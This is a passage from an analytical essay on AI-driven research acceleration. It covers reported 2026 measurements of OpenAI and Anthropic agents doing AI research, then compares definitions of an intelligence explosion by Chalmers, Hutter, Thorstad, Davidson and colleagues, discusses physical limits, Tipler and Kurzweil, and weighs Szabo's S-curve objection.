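All these calculations assume that AI can do the whole job. Until it can, people do the remaining steps at human speed, and those steps limit how short a round can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how far its own agents have got. Its main estimates are of how often they finish a research task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

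| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, so the models may have improved less than this suggests.

The type of task matters more than its length. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time, their lowest rate, at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Watching a run helps avoid wasted weeks but can't shorten a good run. Better code for running models would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which is the feedback that a software explosion needs.

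Judgement is another weak point. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". In the sample of ideas the researchers discussed, people had come up with those behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the main training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

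OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its people. Under the formula with the cap of 32, losing that much compute would slow research by 17 percent, and losing that many people by 23 percent. If the answers are accurate, the agents make research 20 to 30 percent faster, which is useful but far from an explosion. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may be poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

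An outside estimate for Anthropic is higher. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. By Anthropic's measure, Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest went at the old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

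AI also helps with work that people lead, which could account for some of the difference. But METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI is also easiest to improve on clearly defined tasks. If the estimate is right, a round that used to take a year now takes a little over six months, and people still do most of the work.

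## Whether bounded growth counts as an explosion

Suppose machine intelligence rises quickly for a few years and then levels off far above the human level. Some writers would call this an intelligence explosion and others would not. Often they just mean different things by "explosion", though they may disagree about what will happen.

### Four definitions

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any period when technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word in a middle sense, for Good's process of machines designing better machines, whether or not either becomes infinite. If physics stopped the process far above the human level, he thinks the result would be "similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate".

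Chalmers does require speed. He allows decades for machines to get from just above the best human to far above, and thinks years would be a reasonable guess. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is already rising, with IQ scores going up by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that at that rate people would gain only 90 points in 300 years, which might take them past the best minds of today, but not as far past them as a person is past a mouse.

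Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in a finite time. He doesn't always stick to this distinction. He says that an upper bound on intelligence would, at face value, make an explosion impossible, but such a bound rules out only a singularity. By his definition, an explosion is still possible if the bound is far enough above the human level, and he goes on to ask how far above it is.

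Thorstad sets the highest standard for an explosion. In the hypothesis he argues against, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and control humanity's future. He cites two supporters who take two to three orders of magnitude as the minimum. Even this hypothesis requires growth to last only until machines are far more intelligent than people, so a limit above that level would not contradict it.

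Davidson and colleagues set the lowest standard, calling it an intelligence explosion if AI's work on AI makes progress very fast. They give no threshold for "very fast" because they think any choice would be fairly arbitrary. Under their definition, progress doesn't have to keep accelerating once AI has replaced human researchers. They fully expect a plateau at the physical limits, and accept that software improvements might level off much sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more specific about speed, describing a century of technological progress in a few years.

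### The argument from distant limits

Since none of these definitions requires infinite growth, people who expect an explosion have a simple answer to the objection that physics sets limits:

1. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence to far above the human level. It does not have to go to infinity.
2. Physics sets a finite ceiling on machine intelligence, which makes a literal singularity impossible.
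3. The ceiling is far above the human level.
4. A ceiling does not stop growth towards levels well below it.
5. The ceiling therefore rules out a literal singularity but not an intelligence explosion.

The definition in the first line is a choice, though a common one. The claim that the ceiling is finite is very probably true. How far the ceiling is above human intelligence is less certain, because the best estimates of headroom are for effective compute, not intelligence. The case for a distant ceiling on intelligence depends mostly on how unlikely it is that evolution stopped near the top. The fourth line is true with the word "stop", but a distant ceiling can still delay the early climb. The delay is negligible under logistic growth but can be years under Gompertz growth.

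The conclusion is only that the ceiling leaves an explosion possible. To show that one is likely, its supporters need the further premise that growth will stay fast for most of the way from the human level to whatever counts as far above it. Suppose "far above" means a million times the human level and the ceiling is a trillion times. If intelligence grows tenfold every year, it reaches a million times the human level in six years. If it grows tenfold in the first year and by 10 percent a year after that, it takes about 122 years. The ceiling is the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the delay.

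Chalmers fills this gap with his proportionality thesis, and suggests that the thesis might need to hold for only the first hundred generations. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations and almost 14,000-fold in a hundred. His argument then doesn't depend on what happens near the ceiling.

The time per generation still matters. 49 generations take 49 years at a year each, but about 12 years at three months each. Chalmers admits that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources such as energy. He thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines, and that a more likely obstacle is people or machines choosing not to continue.

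### Who has claimed infinity

Physical limits rule out a literal singularity, but very few people have predicted one. Yudkowsky's version of the halving series ends with the word "Singularity", but Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and dropped its estimated date of 2021.

Kurzweil, whose books helped make the word popular, did not believe in the infinity either. According to Ord, he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and preferred the growth law

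dA/dt = kA log A.

Ord shows how this law might arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every ten years and A starts at 10, A reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty and 100 million after thirty. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite on every date.

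Kurzweil (2005) says in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* that his Singularity does not reach infinite levels of anything. He thought the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, or perhaps 10^120. He expected the civilisation of 2099 to reach 10^60, which is 30 orders of magnitude below the lower of those two limits.

He then speculates that if our descendants could colonise other universes, their intelligence would eventually pass any finite level, just like a mathematical singularity. The comparison isn't quite right, because ordinary exponential growth also passes every finite level eventually, while a literal singularity has to do so before a fixed date.

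The physicist Frank Tipler is an exception. Chalmers counts him as one of about four among his 26 commentators who wholeheartedly supported the idea of a singularity. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), Tipler claims that the known laws of physics guarantee it. In his wider theory, the universe will collapse to a final point, the Omega Point. He argues that life must "diverge in intelligence" to survive until then, and that the complexity of the universe will go to infinity as the end approaches.

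Tipler outlined the argument in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. It starts from unitarity, a principle of quantum mechanics which implies that information never disappears. Tipler says that a black hole would violate this principle if it evaporated completely. Every black hole would eventually evaporate in a universe that expanded forever, so he concludes that the universe must collapse before that happens. If some regions of the collapsing universe could no longer exchange signals with others, Bekenstein's bound would force its entropy towards zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. All regions must therefore stay in contact, and Tipler says that only intelligent life could steer the collapse to keep them in contact.

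The first step is the easiest to doubt. Many physicists think the radiation from a black hole carries its information out, in which case the black hole can evaporate completely without breaking any rule. Kurzweil reported that even Stephen Hawking, who discovered the radiation, seemed to have accepted this view. The evidence on the expansion of the universe doesn't help Tipler either, because the expansion is speeding up. In 1994 he predicted a period of acceleration but placed it in the contracting phase, a mistake he now calls the worst of his life. He replies that future life will learn to control the acceleration.

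Tipler believes infinite intelligence will arise at the end of the universe, with almost all of the computing done when the whole universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres. This gives forecasters no reason to expect infinite intelligence on any timescale they care about.

### Height, speed, acceleration and cause

The definitions differ on what level intelligence must reach, how fast it must get there, whether growth must accelerate, and whether the cause must be machines improving machines.

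| Definition | How high? | How fast? | Must it accelerate? | Must machines drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Far above human | Within decades | No | Yes |
| Hutter ("explosion") | Far above human | Rapidly | No | Not in the definition |
| Thorstad | Orders of magnitude above human | Quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson and colleagues | No set level | Very fast | No | Yes |

Acceleration causes the most confusion because, as Thorstad notes, a growth rate can mean either the amount added each year or the percentage increase. Exponential growth accelerates in amount but not in percentage. Logistic growth also accelerates in amount until it is halfway to the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the amount added each year keeps rising for the first 19 of about 20 doublings.

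Davidson and colleagues instead say progress accelerates if each jump in ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. Each jump requires roughly the same multiple of effective compute, so steady exponential growth produces jumps at regular intervals. Acceleration in their sense therefore requires faster-than-exponential growth.

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whose clock measures it. Hutter imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If its owners speed up the whole simulation, including the minds' surroundings, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. People outside see everything inside speed up until they can no longer follow it, and they might then mistake it for noise. Hutter wonders whether an explosion that neither group experiences has happened at all. For forecasting, outside time is the useful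 measure because it also determines how long people have to react.

Growth can meet some of the criteria and fail others, as four test cases show. In each case, machines start at about human level and do the research on better machines.

- **Fast logistic growth.** Intelligence doubles every month at first and levels off at a million times the human level. It gets halfway to the ceiling in 20 months.
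- **Slow logistic growth.** The curve and ceiling are the same, but the first doubling takes 20 years. Getting halfway takes about 400 years.
- **A short burst.** Growth accelerates for a few months and then stops at twice the human level.
- **A constant speed-up.** This is Ord's example, in which AI makes progress ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. If people alone would have reached level A(t) at time t, the actual level is A(10t).

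| Case | Far above human? | Fast? | Accelerating? | Feeds on itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast logistic growth | Yes | Yes | In amount, up to halfway | Yes |
| Slow logistic growth | Yes | No | In amount, up to halfway | Yes |
| Short burst | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant tenfold speed-up | If it lasts | Yes | Only when it begins | Partly |

Fast logistic growth counts as an explosion under the definitions of Chalmers, Hutter, and Davidson and colleagues. It even satisfies Thorstad's definition if growth has to accelerate only in absolute amount, not in percentage rate, and his summary of the hypothesis allows for prolonged exponential growth. A ceiling therefore does not disqualify it under any of the four definitions.

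Slow logistic growth fails all of them, although it reaches the same ceiling. The height of the ceiling alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The short burst rises most sharply but ends at the lowest level. That level, twice the human one, is only a fiftieth of even the lower end of the range that Thorstad cites. Davidson and colleagues set no minimum level, so the burst might count as an explosion under their definition if it were fast enough, which suggests that the definition is too generous.

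The constant speed-up is the hardest to classify. The feedback is only partial, because AI does the extra research but better AI does not speed it up further. The total gain depends on how fast progress was before and how long the speed-up lasts. DeepMind's calculation of effective compute uses a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency. Ten years of that progress in one year would multiply efficiency by 3^10, or about 59,000. If this pace held to the end, which is unlikely, the 12 or 13 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues estimate for software would run out in less than three years.

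Growth can therefore be very large without accelerating after the first jump. Ord warns that a decade of progress each year would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

### A bomb and a log

Ordinary explosions are finite too. Ord takes the term "generation time" partly from nuclear chain reactions, where it means the time between one atom splitting and the splits it causes. Suppose each uranium atom that splits causes two more to split ten nanoseconds later. Starting from one atom, the reaction would use up almost all of a kilogram in about 81 generations, or less than a microsecond. The amount of uranium strictly limits the reaction, but we still call it an explosion.

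The reaction also has a constant doubling time. If an explosion had to accelerate in percentage terms, this one would not qualify.

Nuclear bombs release well below the maximum energy their fuel could yield. The one dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram split before the blast drove the rest apart. An intelligence explosion could similarly end far short of what physics allows and still change the world.

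But the comparison does not show that AI will behave like a bomb. A burning log also has limited fuel, and its heat ignites more of it, yet it burns for hours. The difference depends on how much each generation of the reaction adds and how long it takes. Physicists can measure both for uranium, and the last atom splits as easily as the first. Nobody can count the undiscovered improvements to AI in advance, and the later ones will probably be harder to find.

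Another difference is that a bomb is finished once it has released its energy, whereas machines that level off far above human ability stay at that level.

### Is an S-curve singular?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money and contracts, made the opposing case more than a decade ago. He accepted that computers help to improve computers, and that growth might for a time be much faster than it was then. But he thought all such growth must turn into an S-curve, because the number of particles within reach limits computing, and in the long run that number can grow no faster than the cube of time. He therefore saw nothing singular about this growth and called the Singularity basically a religious idea. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, he noted, describes the Singularity as a period rather than a moment, and Szabo asked why anyone would then call it a singularity.

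The limit is cubic because a civilisation spreading at the speed of light fills a sphere whose radius is proportional to the time since it set out. After 1,000 years the volume is growing by 0.3 percent a year, and the next eightfold increase takes another 1,000 years. This is extremely slow by the standards of computing, but it becomes the main constraint only after machines have used up the room for improvement nearby, which could be more than 20 orders of magnitude on Earth alone.

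Szabo also attacked the idea, associated with the novelist Vernor Vinge, that a singularity is a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. By that standard, he said, the stock market is a permanent singularity. One reader replied that people can predict quite a lot about the market, such as its average return over decades, but cannot say whether any humans would exist after a singularity. This is a fair answer, though it makes unpredictability a matter of degree.

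A philosophical version of the objection is that Chalmers wants the benefits of both a literal and a metaphorical reading of "singularity". On this view, a literal singularity is only a quirk of the equations, like the infinite speed that a simple formula gives for water at the exact centre of a drain. If the word is a metaphor, the infinite series of machines no longer supports it, and the evidence is too weak to favour this forecast over others. The objection is right about literal singularities, but Chalmers's main argument does not use the infinite series, since it needs only a few dozen generations of machines. The complaint about weak evidence is more serious, and it does not depend on the word "singularity".

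Szabo had a better objection that did not depend on the word. He pointed out that machines had taken over arithmetic, bookkeeping and typesetting one at a time, each with its own burst of growth. He expected this to continue, with specialised machines easily beating any general intelligence in the market. If he was right, there would be many separate S-curves and no general ability that improves itself.

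That forecast now looks wrong, because the same general-purpose language models write software, work on mathematical problems and answer everyday questions. He also argued that programs learn well only where a computer can simulate the real world accurately, so progress would be much slower everywhere else. That argument has held up better, and it is close to Ord's worry about tasks whose answers no computer can check.

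### Which disagreements are about words

Two people who agree on how high machine intelligence will rise, when, along what curve and for what reasons can disagree only about what to call it. Szabo's complaint about S-curves is mostly about wording, because Chalmers also expects growth to be finite. Szabo's claim about specialised machines is a more substantive disagreement, since it predicts a different future.

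Thorstad and Forethought are partly arguing about different claims. Thorstad could be right that intelligence will not accelerate through several orders of magnitude, even if AI makes research ten times as fast. He says that some weaker economic claims about AI deserve serious consideration, and he separates them from the hypothesis he rejects. Evidence of a tenfold speed-up would therefore not refute him, and Davidson and colleagues could still be right if acceleration eventually stops.

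Thorstad disagrees with Davidson and colleagues about the facts as well as about what to call an explosion. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50 percent chance that improvements in software alone would keep AI progress accelerating. They raise this to about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 percent if AI and robots build the chips too. Thorstad thinks the case for sustained acceleration is far too weak to justify much confidence in it. Better data on how quickly returns to research diminish could change either side's view.

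A loose definition makes an explosion easier to predict but makes the prediction less informative. Someone who argues that AI research will speed up tenfold has not yet shown that machines will be as far above us as we are above mice. Critics make a similar mistake when they refute infinite growth and then dismiss the tenfold speed-up too. The critics' mistake seems more dangerous, because even a government that had ruled out infinite growth would have only one year to deal with changes it had expected to take ten.
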